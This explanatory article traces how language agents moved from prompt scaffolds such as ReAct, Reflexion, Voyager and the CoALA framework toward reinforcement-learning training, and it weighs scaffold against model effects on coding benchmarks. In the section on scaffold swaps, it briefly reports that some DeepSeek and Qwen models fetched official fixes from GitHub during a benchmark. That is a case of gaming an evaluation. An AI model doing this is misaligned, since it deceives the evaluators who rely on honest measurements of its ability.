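# Scaffolding or Training: How Language-Agent Researchers Think AI Agents Are Built

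## How did ReAct, Reflexion and Voyager turn a language model into an agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes an action in an environment, such as a website or a game, receives the result, and acts again. A language agent chooses those actions using a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. Plans, program code and commands are all text, so a language model can write them too.

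A language model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and on its prompt, which is the text it reads. Developers can change the model's behaviour by changing either one. They can change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, or through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Or they can leave the weights alone and add instructions, worked examples, search results or notes from an earlier attempt to the prompt. The scaffold is the set of prompts, code, tools and memory used to assemble that text, carry out the model's commands and store whatever should persist.

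From 2022 to 2024, a group of researchers, many of them at Princeton University, built agents mostly by scaffolding. Shunyu Yao, a leading member of the group and then a Princeton doctoral student, argued in his 2025 essay "The Second Half" that reinforcement learning had since become the better route. The disagreement matters for safety as well as engineering, because the source of an agent's ability affects how anyone would build a dangerous one.

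### A language model proposes, a trained network picks

Yao's work on agents began with text adventure games, in which the player reads a description and types a command. One of them, Zork I, recognises 697 words, which allows about 200 billion four-word commands. Nearly all of them are meaningless to the game, so an RL system that starts by trying commands at random makes no progress.

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, used a language model to narrow the choice of commands. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million weights, on 426 transcripts of people playing text games. The fine-tuned model, CALM (Contextual Action Language Model), read the last two observations and the command between them, then proposed 30 plausible next commands. A separate, smaller network estimated how much future score each command would bring, and the agent used these estimates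 to choose one. Only this second network learned by RL. Training moved its estimate Q(o, a), for command a after observation o, towards r + γ·max Q(o′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the value of the best next command, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Training ran for a million steps on each game.

On 28 games absent from the fine-tuning transcripts, the combination averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, against 5.6% for NAIL, an agent that used handwritten rules. Picking at random from CALM's proposals gave 1.8%, so RL raised the score substantially. But the RL had to start over with every game, whereas the language model carried over to games it had never seen. The researchers had not used RL to update GPT-2's weights because they feared tying the model to one game.

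Yao (2024) is blunter about RL in *Language Agents*, a Princeton dissertation. A person new to Zork can look at a nailed-up door and a rug and reason about what to try, while an RL agent needs "millions of interactions to overfit the game". A follow-up experiment supports this criticism. When Yao and co-workers replaced every observation and command with a meaningless string of characters, the RL network's average score over 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%, so the network was not using the meaning of the words.

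### Thoughts as actions

In 2020, GPT-2 without fine-tuning could not produce commands that the games accepted. Two years later, much larger models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers could therefore simplify the design by dropping the separate network and having the language model reason in words before it acted.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a joint project of Princeton and Google, adds language to the set of actions an agent can take. At step t, an agent has a context cₜ, the record of all observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each next action. Normally the action comes from a set A that the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from L, called a "thought", has no effect on the environment and gets no reply. It is added to the context,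 so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

The scaffold that implements this is small. A program sends the model one to six worked examples, written by hand by the researchers, followed by the new task. The model continues the text with a thought or an action. If it is an action, the program carries it out, appends the observation, and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model issues a closing command or reaches the step limit. The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing any of its weights.

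A run from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, shows what the thoughts contribute. The task is to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, and the opening text lists the room's furniture. The model's first thought is that it needs to find a pepper shaker, most likely in a cabinet or on a countertop. It searches the cabinets, then the countertops, where it finds a pepper shaker and takes it. Its second thought is that it now has the shaker and needs to put it in the drawer. The drawer is closed, so the model opens it and puts the shaker in.

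The whole run contains two thoughts, one to supply common sense about kitchens and one to track progress. When the prompt contained only actions, the model opened the drawer first, went to the sink, and tried twice to pick up a pepper shaker that was not there.

On factual questions, ReAct let the model search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or give an answer. One question was what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps but cannot act, it answered "iPhone, iPad, iPod Touch" from memory. With ReAct, the model searched for the remote, found that the program was a media centre called Front Row, failed to find a page of that name, tried "Front Row (software)" instead, and correctly answered that the keyboard's function keys can control it.

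The table gives the main results as percentages. The first three columns show results for PaLM with different prompts, and the last shows the best of the trained systems the researchers listed for comparison.

| Benchmark | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
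| ALFWorld (household tasks) | – | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a request) | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

ReAct became known for the results in the bottom two rows. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained on 1,000 to 100,000 task instances by 34 points on ALFWorld and about 10 on WebShop.

The 34-point lead should be discounted somewhat, because it compares the best of six ReAct prompts with BUTLER, an agent trained purely by imitating expert runs. The average ReAct prompt scored 57 and the worst 48, still ahead of BUTLER's 37. Yao and colleagues note in a footnote that another team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and done much better than BUTLER, but they left that result out of the comparison because the model had trained on all task types together. On WebShop, the trained systems included one that used RL, which at 28.7% did no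 better than imitation alone. An acting-only prompt with a single example matched these systems, so PaLM's pretraining accounts for much of the result. Adding thoughts contributed another ten points, still short of the 59.6% that human experts reached.

ReAct's results in the top two rows are weaker. On HotpotQA, it scored slightly below reasoning alone (chain-of-thought prompting), and the specialised systems scored far higher than every prompting method. The researchers read through 200 runs to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in a loop of the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed from a useless search result. Combining the two methods, with a rule for when to switch between them,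 gave the best scores of any prompting method, 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task. It finds that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains the result. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the agent's performance. The original experiments could not have detected this dependence on the examples, because each of the six types of chore had its own prompt with examples of the same type. Given the same examples, PaLM did better with thoughts than without in all six variants of the prompt, but the experiments don't show how much of that lead would remain with examples that resembled the task less.

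ReAct's results also depended on the model. The same prompts scored 78% on ALFWorld with GPT-3 in place of PaLM. On HotpotQA, with versions of PaLM a ninth of the size or smaller, ReAct was the worst of the four methods when prompted but the best after fine-tuning.

### Learning by rewriting the prompt

A ReAct agent keeps nothing after an attempt ends, so if it fails and starts again, it is liable to fail in the same way. Reflexion adds a memory that lasts between attempts. Noah Shinn of Northeastern University led the work. An early version had no Princeton authors, but Yao and his adviser, Karthik Narasimhan, co-authored the later one.

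*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the agent into three roles, each of which a language model can fill. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the score is bad, a model in the third role receives the full record of the attempt and the score, and writes a note on what went wrong. The scaffold saves the note, resets the environment, and adds the note to the actor's prompt for the next attempt. It keeps only the last one to three notes because prompts at the time could not hold much more.

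In one ALFWorld run, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its written reflection, it said that it should have looked for the lamp first and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. It succeeded because it remembered where the lamp was. Its diagnosis was wrong, since it took the mug first in the successful run as well.

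Reflexion calls this "verbal reinforcement learning", although no weights change. It treats an agent's policy as depending on both the weights and the memory, so rewriting the memory alters the probability of each action, just as retraining would. Where ordinary RL turns a reward into a gradient, a small numerical adjustment to every weight, Reflexion turns it into a sentence of advice, which Shinn and colleagues liken to a "semantic" gradient. The advice takes little compute to produce, a person can read it, and unlike a bare score, it can name the exact step that went wrong. However, it isn't guaranteed to be right. Yao later classed changes to weights and changes to memory as "learning" in CoALA, a general framework for language agents.

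On ALFWorld, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 points better than ReAct without reflections. That figure counts every task solved within 12 attempts, so it isn't comparable to ReAct's 71%, which is for single attempts. The 22-point comparison is fair because the plain ReAct agent could also retry, but it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the reported gain was 20 points, but the environment told the agent after each attempt whether its answer was correct, which isn't possible when someone asks a real question.

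Programming avoids that problem, because the agent can write its own tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. In an ablation (an experiment that removes one part at a time) on 50 hard problems in another language, Rust, only tests and written reflection together raised the score. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and adding tests without reflection left that unchanged. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its code was already right and went on to damage it. With both, it rose to 68%. That is a gain of only four problems, so the pattern across the conditions is more informative than the size of the gain.

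On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Reflexion scored 77%, three points below plain GPT-4, because the agent's own tests were less reliable there. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16% were wrong, against about 1% on HumanEval.

Reflexion also failed to improve StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. The task required more varied searches than the reflections could prompt. The design is still in use despite these results. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) runs Reflexion on top of ReAct, with a memory of three notes, and cites as its advantage that it uses less compute than real RL.

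### Skills that outlast the task

Reflexion's notes help an agent retry a task it has failed. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, reuses what worked on earlier tasks when it takes on new ones. A different group, at NVIDIA, Caltech, the University of Texas at Austin, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Voyager*, 2023). They had no access to GPT-4's weights and used the model only by sending it text.

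Minecraft has no set goal, so Voyager uses GPT-4 to choose tasks. It gives GPT-4 the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, along with the tasks the agent has completed and failed, and prompts it to propose a next task that is new but not too hard. The overall aim in the prompt is to discover as many different things as possible.

In response to a second prompt, GPT-4 writes a program to perform the task. The scaffold runs it in the game and returns any error messages and a report of what happened. In one case, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an acacia axe, which Minecraft does not have. The game returned an error identifying the problem, and the next version of the code made a wooden axe. After each round, GPT-4 checks in a separate call whether the task is done and, if it isn't, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

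The scaffold saves each program that passes the check in a skill library, indexed by a numerical summary of the program's description. It can then retrieve the five most relevant programs for a later task. New programs can call old ones, so simple skills build up into complicated ones.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a popular agent program of the time, and was the only agent to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs. ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool, even though Reflexion could use Voyager's checking module. These results are weak evidence against either design, because their inventors made them for text tasks with a definite goal, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to an open-ended game.

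Voyager's ablations are more useful. Replacing the self-set curriculum with a random order of tasks cut the number of items the agent discovered by 93%, since many tasks are impossible without the right tools. Removing the self-check cut it by 73%. Without the skill library, the agent started well and then levelled off. The library's effect was clearer in a test that put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and in 11 without it, but typically needed about 50% more rounds without it. Giving the same library to AutoGPT raised its successes from none to four.

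None of this cleanly separates the scaffold's effect from the model's. GPT-4 drew up the curriculum and did the checking, so removing either part also removes some of GPT-4's contribution. When the researchers kept the scaffold but used the older GPT-3.5 to write the programs, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. According to the researchers, neither GPT-3.5 nor any open model of the day could write code well enough for Voyager to work as intended.

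## Why did Shunyu Yao turn from designed architectures to reinforcement learning?

The agents of 2022 and 2023 shared many parts, but each team had its own names for those parts. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Yao, Narasimhan and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, all at Princeton, proposed a common plan for describing and building such agents, called CoALA. They advised developers to assemble agents from separate, well-defined modules. In April 2025 Yao, by then at OpenAI, argued that one general training recipe beats most methods designed for particular tasks.

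Yao had been training language models to act since 2019, so the turn to reinforcement learning was a smaller change than it sounds. The change was in how widely Yao expected the results of training to carry over from one task to another.

### Rules, memories and a decision cycle

CoALA borrows from production systems, which AI researchers took up in the 1960s. A production system is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. One example, from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, is a thermostat. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns the furnace on. If the temperature is below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. When the temperature is below 32 and the furnace is off, both conditions hold, so the system also needs a way to choose which rule to run. Researchers later built "cognitive architectures", such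 as Soar, which added a way to choose, several kinds of memory, and connections to sensors and motors. These architectures fell out of favour because people had to write many rules in advance, and could do so only for situations that formal logic can describe.

A language model can be seen as a production system without those limits. Given a text X, it can apply the rule X → XY for any continuation Y, with probability P(Y | X). The model learns the rules and their priorities from training on text, so nobody has to write them by hand, and a prompt shifts the priorities towards the task. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the control procedures of the old architectures might suit language models too.

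This is an argument by analogy, and they ran no experiments to test it. Soar needed an elaborate control procedure because a single rule contains no information about the rest of the task. How much a language model needs such a procedure depends on how good the model is, which they discuss at the end of the paper.

CoALA gives an agent four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what matters right now, such as the goal and the latest observation. Episodic memory holds records of past experience, and semantic memory holds facts, including any the agent has worked out itself, such as a Reflexion note that the kitchen has no dishwasher. Procedural memory is the agent's know-how. It is stored partly in the scaffold's code and partly in the model's weights, and a person can read only the code.

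The agent's actions are either external or internal. In external actions, the agent affects a physical or digital environment or sends messages to people and other agents. Internal actions affect only the agent's memory. Retrieval copies something from long-term into working memory, reasoning uses the language model to add to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

The agent uses these in a repeated decision cycle. It proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then starts again with what it has observed. Most agents of the time skipped evaluation and selection. ReAct reasons, proposes a single action and executes it, and it has no long-term memory apart from its fixed code and weights. Voyager has every type of action and can add to its procedural memory, a library of skills, but it also proposes one program at a time. Tree of Thoughts, another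 method of Yao's, comes closer to the full cycle. It has the model propose several partial solutions to a puzzle, rate them, pursue the most promising and back up when one fails.

For Sumers and colleagues, perhaps the most important lesson was that "agents should be structured and modular". Standard parts would let researchers compare agents and reuse each other's code, much as OpenAI's Gym, a shared set of test environments, had helped RL research. In their example of a shopping assistant, semantic memory would list the goods for sale and episodic memory would record each customer's purchases. The assistant could write to the purchase records but only read the list of goods and its own code.

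However, they advise developers to use code "sparingly", because it is brittle and covers only the situations that its designer foresaw. A model's weights are harder to read than code but cope better with new situations. They would keep code for general procedures that make up for a known weakness of the model, such as tree search, which helps because a model that writes one word at a time tends to commit itself too early. They also note that an elaborate decision procedure like Voyager's can fit one problem better, while a simple one like ReAct's is easier to apply to others. Yao's later argument against hand-made methods starts from much the same trade-off.

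Each new GPT model had made some part of the surrounding machinery unnecessary. GPT-2 had needed a separate RL network to play text games, GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, and only GPT-4 had begun to judge its own work reliably. In the paper's closing discussion, Sumers and colleagues imagined a future "GPT-N" that lists its possible actions, simulates and rates each one, and keeps its whole long-term memory in one very long prompt. Its successor might do all this "implicitly in neurons", without writing down any reasoning. They thought such extremes unlikely in the near future, and suggested that CoALA could still guide researchers looking for the corresponding circuits inside the network. They expected larger models to bring the new abilities, and did not predict that RL would produce them.

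### "The Second Half"

Yao's essay *The Second Half*, which grew out of talks at Stanford and Columbia, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers invented training methods and models and used benchmarks to show that they worked. Yao argues that the second half begins because "RL finally generalizes." He means that a single recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer and answering long questions. Its ingredients are pretraining on huge amounts of text, large amounts of data and computing power, and the combination of reasoning with acting.

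Yao explains the recipe by splitting RL into three components. The algorithm is the rule for changing the agent in response to rewards. The environment is whatever the agent acts in. The priors are what the agent knows before RL begins.

For decades, RL researchers worked mainly on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, building Gym and starting projects meant to turn the web and the whole computer into a game. Its RL agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but they never came close to using a computer, and what they learned in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao says they lacked prior knowledge. Once GPT-3 had learned common sense and language from text, OpenAI could turn it into an agent that browses the web (WebGPT) and one that chats (ChatGPT).

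Pretraining on text helped less with tasks unlike anything on the internet. Yao had seen this with CALM, whose RL training had to start over with every game. Yao argues that people do better at unfamiliar games because they can think as well as act. A player who reads that a dungeon is dangerous can reason that a weapon would help, that none is in sight, and that the locked chest may contain one. Such reasoning lets the player apply what they already know to a game they have never seen. Yao therefore wants RL environments to treat reasoning as an action, as ReAct did.

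Classical RL theory suggests that this should make learning harder. Yao gives the example of two boxes, one holding $1 million and the other nothing. Someone who picks at random can expect $500,000. Adding n empty boxes lowers this to $1 million/(n + 2), which approaches zero as n grows. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes, since there are infinitely many and none earns anything directly. Yao answers that a person has met these boxes before, in all kinds of games, and that choosing them is good preparation for choosing the box with the money.

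The example allows only one choice, but an agent can think first and then act, and thinking is useful because it can improve that action. If thinking raised the chance of picking the right box from 50% to 90%, it would be worth $400,000 even though it pays nothing itself. This doesn't explain why thoughts learned from text should improve choices in unfamiliar environments. Yao's summary is that "language generalizes through reasoning in agents", and he apologizes for not fully making sense of it.

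Yao adds that once an agent has good priors and can reason as one of its actions, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part". His evidence is a list of successes: OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1, and agents that do research or operate a computer. The list shows that the recipe had worked several times, but not how much each ingredient contributed. Measuring that would take experiments that vary one ingredient while holding the others fixed.

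In the essay's best-known comparison, Yao imagines a researcher whose technique, designed for one task, raises the score by 5%. OpenAI's next reasoning model then raises it by 30%, even though nobody built the model for that task. Yao ties neither figure to an actual task or benchmark. He had worked on two of OpenAI's agents, Operator and Deep Research, and may have been drawing on unpublished company results, but readers could not check them.

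Yao reasons that if a general recipe can solve most benchmarks, the harder job is deciding what to measure. By 2025, AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and passed law exams, yet in Yao's view the economy had barely changed. Yao blames this partly on how benchmarks test agents. They usually give an agent a task and leave it alone until it finishes, while a real customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. They also treat every task as independent, while a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as she becomes familiar with it.

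One alternative Yao mentions is tau-bench, which simulates the customer and which Yao built with Shinn and Narasimhan in 2024. Testing agents on a sequence of related tasks would require long-term memory, a central part of CoALA. Yao allows for such additions, proposing that researchers solve the new tasks with the recipe "or augment the recipe with novel components". The essay criticizes small improvements designed for one benchmark, and that criticism wouldn't apply to a scaffold that gives an agent something training can't.

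### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

RL is much older than language models, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* mentions that it was used in the programs that mastered Go and chess. To apply it to a language agent, developers need a set of tasks and a way to score attempts, such as running tests on a program the agent has repaired. They let the model attempt the same task several times, inside a scaffold that carries out its actions. The attempts differ because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A grader scores each trajectory, the full record of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the better trajectories more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

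DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called group relative policy optimization, which judges each attempt against the others at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose an agent tries four times to repair a program and succeeds once, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. In its simplest form, the update changes the weights in the direction that increases

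Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ · log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the text aₜ it wrote at step t, given everything before it. The sum leaves out the observations, because the environment wrote those. In practice developers also limit the size of each update, so that one lucky attempt can't change the model too much.

Every step of the successful attempt gets the same +1.73, including any that were pointless. The method relies on repetition over thousands of tasks to separate useful steps from pointless ones, because only the useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. A Reflexion note can identify the faulty step after a single failure, but that information is lost when the scaffold deletes the note. RL needs far more attempts, but its results stay in the model's weights.

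Thoughts are part of the trajectory too, so RL strengthens whatever reasoning tended to come before success, with no need for ReAct's handwritten examples.

The formula also shows why priors matter so much. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time produces a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, 68% of the time. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts produces one only 0.4% of the time, so most of the computation is wasted. Pretraining raises the starting success rate enough to produce mixed groups that RL can learn from. This supports Yao's ordering of the three components, though it doesn't show that training on one set of tasks will help on others.

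Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, likewise wrote in a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025) that RL on automatically checkable rewards had become "the de facto new major stage" of training that year. He added that models trained this way, on mathematics and coding puzzles for example, develop strategies that look like reasoning without being taught them. This confirms that RL had spread for tasks that a program can grade, but Yao's list also included creative writing, which has no such check.

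### Training was part of the plan from the start

Yao's essay is hard to describe as a conversion, because his earlier work already included training models. In the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories that had reached the right answer and fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model.

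Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on reasoning without searches, worked much less well. The researchers thought this was because such training taught the models to memorize facts, some possibly invented, whereas trajectories with searches taught them how to look facts up. They suggested in both the introduction and the conclusion that combining ReAct with RL could produce stronger agents. They also noted that prompting is limited because a complicated task may need more worked examples than fit in the prompt.

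A year later, *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which Yao and Narasimhan co-wrote, argued at length for fine-tuning agents. The paper appeared within weeks of CoALA. It calls fine-tuning an "overlooked direction" and objects that most agents relied on models that nobody had trained to act. The researchers had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool, kept 500 successful trajectories, and used them to fine-tune other models. This raised the share of correct answers from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for GPT-3.5. The larger Llama-2-13B reached 34.4% after fine-tuning, better than GPT-3.5 with any of the prompts they tried.

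Fine-tuning also made the agent faster and less sensitive to bad search results. GPT-3.5 no longer needed worked examples in its prompt, so the time per question fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. When the researchers made the search tool return a random result half the time, the prompted agent's score fell from 31.4% to 22.6%, while the fine-tuned agent's score fell only from 39.2% to 37.2%.

However, training on HotpotQA barely helped with yes/no or multiple-choice questions, though it did help with another set of questions in a similar style. The amount of data also mattered, as Llama models could not even learn the format from 200 trajectories. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) reports a smaller version of the experiment. An agent fine-tuned on 162 examples did worse than a prompted ReAct agent on HotpotQA, while one fine-tuned on 283 yes/no questions did better than the prompted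 agent on a yes/no benchmark. An agent that took account of the model's uncertainty, with no fine-tuning, beat both the prompted and fine-tuned agents on both benchmarks.

None of this work used RL. In FireAct, a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one. The best student, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, scored 39.2%, while its teacher, GPT-4, scored 42.0% with a ReAct prompt. Training only on successful trajectories is already a crude use of reward, but it discards the failures and limits the student to what the teacher can do. RL lets a model learn from its own successes and failures, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit it.

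Yao's May 2024 dissertation falls between the two positions. In the abstract, he presents language agents as a departure from agents built through "extensive rule design or learning". Yet the first item in his chapter on future work is "Training LLMs for agents". He hoped for a cycle in which better models make better agents possible and those agents supply data for training the next models.

Further down, Yao presents RL as one way for agents to go beyond imitating people, with curiosity as a possible reward. The RL work Yao cites there is Reflexion, which doesn't change the model's weights. So Yao was committed to training models for agents well before the essay, but had not yet made ordinary RL central. OpenAI's first reasoning models and R1 came out in between, and the essay credits them to the recipe.

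### Yao at Tencent

According to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, Yao joined the Chinese internet company Tencent in December 2025 and now leads development of its Hunyuan language models. (A physicist with the same romanized name worked at Anthropic.) In a public conversation at a Tencent conference in June 2026, Yao restated the essay's argument and complained that people were overusing the phrase "second half".

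In a conversation transcribed in 智东西's *刚刚！汤道生姚顺雨对谈50分钟，回应腾讯AI慢之疑！讲透AI下半场* (2026), Yao said that AlphaGo's method worked only for board games and a translation model could only translate, but pretraining and post-training (the later stages, including RL) can be applied to any problem. Finding good problems is now the harder part, Yao said, and when building a model, infrastructure and data take more work than the algorithm, which is comparatively simple. Yao also recalled that the dissertation's plan to train models for agents had seemed ambitious at the time but in hindsight was perhaps not ambitious enough.

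Yao put more weight on context than in 2025. Models are getting better at turning complicated input into output, Yao argued, so the advantage goes to whoever has the input, whether that is what a person is doing or what a company knows about itself. The environment also limits an agent, which can't order food without a tool for it. Yao said that the Hunyuan team had recently done a lot of work on "context learning", getting a model to learn from the material it is given, and that feedback from users of Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, had helped. The scaffold supplies the information and tools an agent needs, so it still matters a good deal in Yao's version of the training view.

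Yao also explained generalization in more practical terms. In his account, coding data alone does not make a good coding agent, because the agent must also chat, search, follow instructions and reason, so data from one product improves others. 智东西 quotes him saying that the chat and search abilities developed with Yuanbao had carried over to Tencent's other products. This is Tencent's report on its own models, and it includes no figures.

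The team has kept to the plan. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* covers a question-and-answer session that Yao and the team held on Reddit on 21 November 2026, shortly after releasing the model Hy4. They said that they were investing heavily in large-scale RL and did not train for leaderboards. They had left out results from some well-known tests because scores had already reached their ceiling. Yao had predicted that this would keep happening.

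The team also described problems the recipe had not solved. Hy4 tends to "overthink", writing very long chains of reasoning, which the team called the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training. They used RL to shorten the reasoning of a cheaper version, Hy4 flash. They also said creative writing, one of the tasks on Yao's 2025 list, was among the areas where the model most needed to improve.

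## How much of an agent's ability comes from training, and how much from its scaffold?

Yao's essay credits a whole recipe without measuring what each part contributes. Researchers can get closer to measuring this by running one model in several scaffolds, so that any consistent difference in score comes from the scaffold, or several models in one scaffold, so that the difference comes from the model. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, pretraining and RL, so comparing models shows what the weights contribute as a whole, not what RL contributes. These experiments also can't divide ability into fixed shares for training and scaffold, because a scaffold that helps with one model or task may hurt with another.

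InterCode, a 2023 benchmark from Yao's group, tested agents on writing SQL database queries and Bash shell commands. With GPT-3.5 as the model, ReAct succeeded on 58.7% of the SQL tasks, compared with 47.3% for simple retrying, but on only 20.5% of the Bash tasks, compared with 46.5%. Retrying had an advantage because the environment told the retrying agent when it had succeeded.

### From an elaborate interface to a hundred lines of code

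The best-known test of a scaffold with the model held fixed is *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), also from Princeton, which Yao and Narasimhan worked on. It used SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in 12 popular Python packages. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the tests. On a 300-problem subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% using an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% using an interface designed for language models.

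The interface showed 100 lines of a file at a time, returned at most 50 search results, and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. Showing whole files instead cut the score to 12.7%, and removing the editing command cut it to 10.3%. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, the score fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model tended to look at every match until it ran out of budget.

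About a year later, the same team released mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, its only tool is the shell, and it adds each step to one long record. Its project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, reports a score of 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The developers had once emphasised tools and special interfaces, but they write that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all".

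Both the model and the problems changed as scores rose from 18% to 74%, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of either change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects more useful scores. SWE-agent with some extra tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. Across different scaffolds, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Opus 4 and 4.5, though the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the Opus models. The narrower range fits the expectation in CoALA that better models would make parts of the scaffold unnecessary.

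### Scaffold swaps and plain reruns

An agent's score also varies between identical runs, because the model picks its words partly at random. Liu and Han (2026) used this variation as a baseline for comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent), then repeated many of the combinations. They had to cut off internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

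On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of problems. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Across scaffolds, the weakest model solved 10 to 15 of the 45, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38.

The exceptions involved OpenCode, which trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems with a DeepSeek model. It probably trailed with Qwen because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Scaffolds had a larger effect on cost, which differed by a factor of three to four with one model.

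*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three other models in three scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares depend on what the researchers compared, and comparing models of similar strength would make the model's share look small.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested whether its own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares a ReAct scaffold with Claude Code, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and a scaffold called Triframe with OpenAI's Codex, both running GPT-5. Triframe resembles CoALA's decision cycle. Before each action, it calls the model once for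 advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals.

METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither commercial scaffold had a significant advantage. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) barely changed the result.

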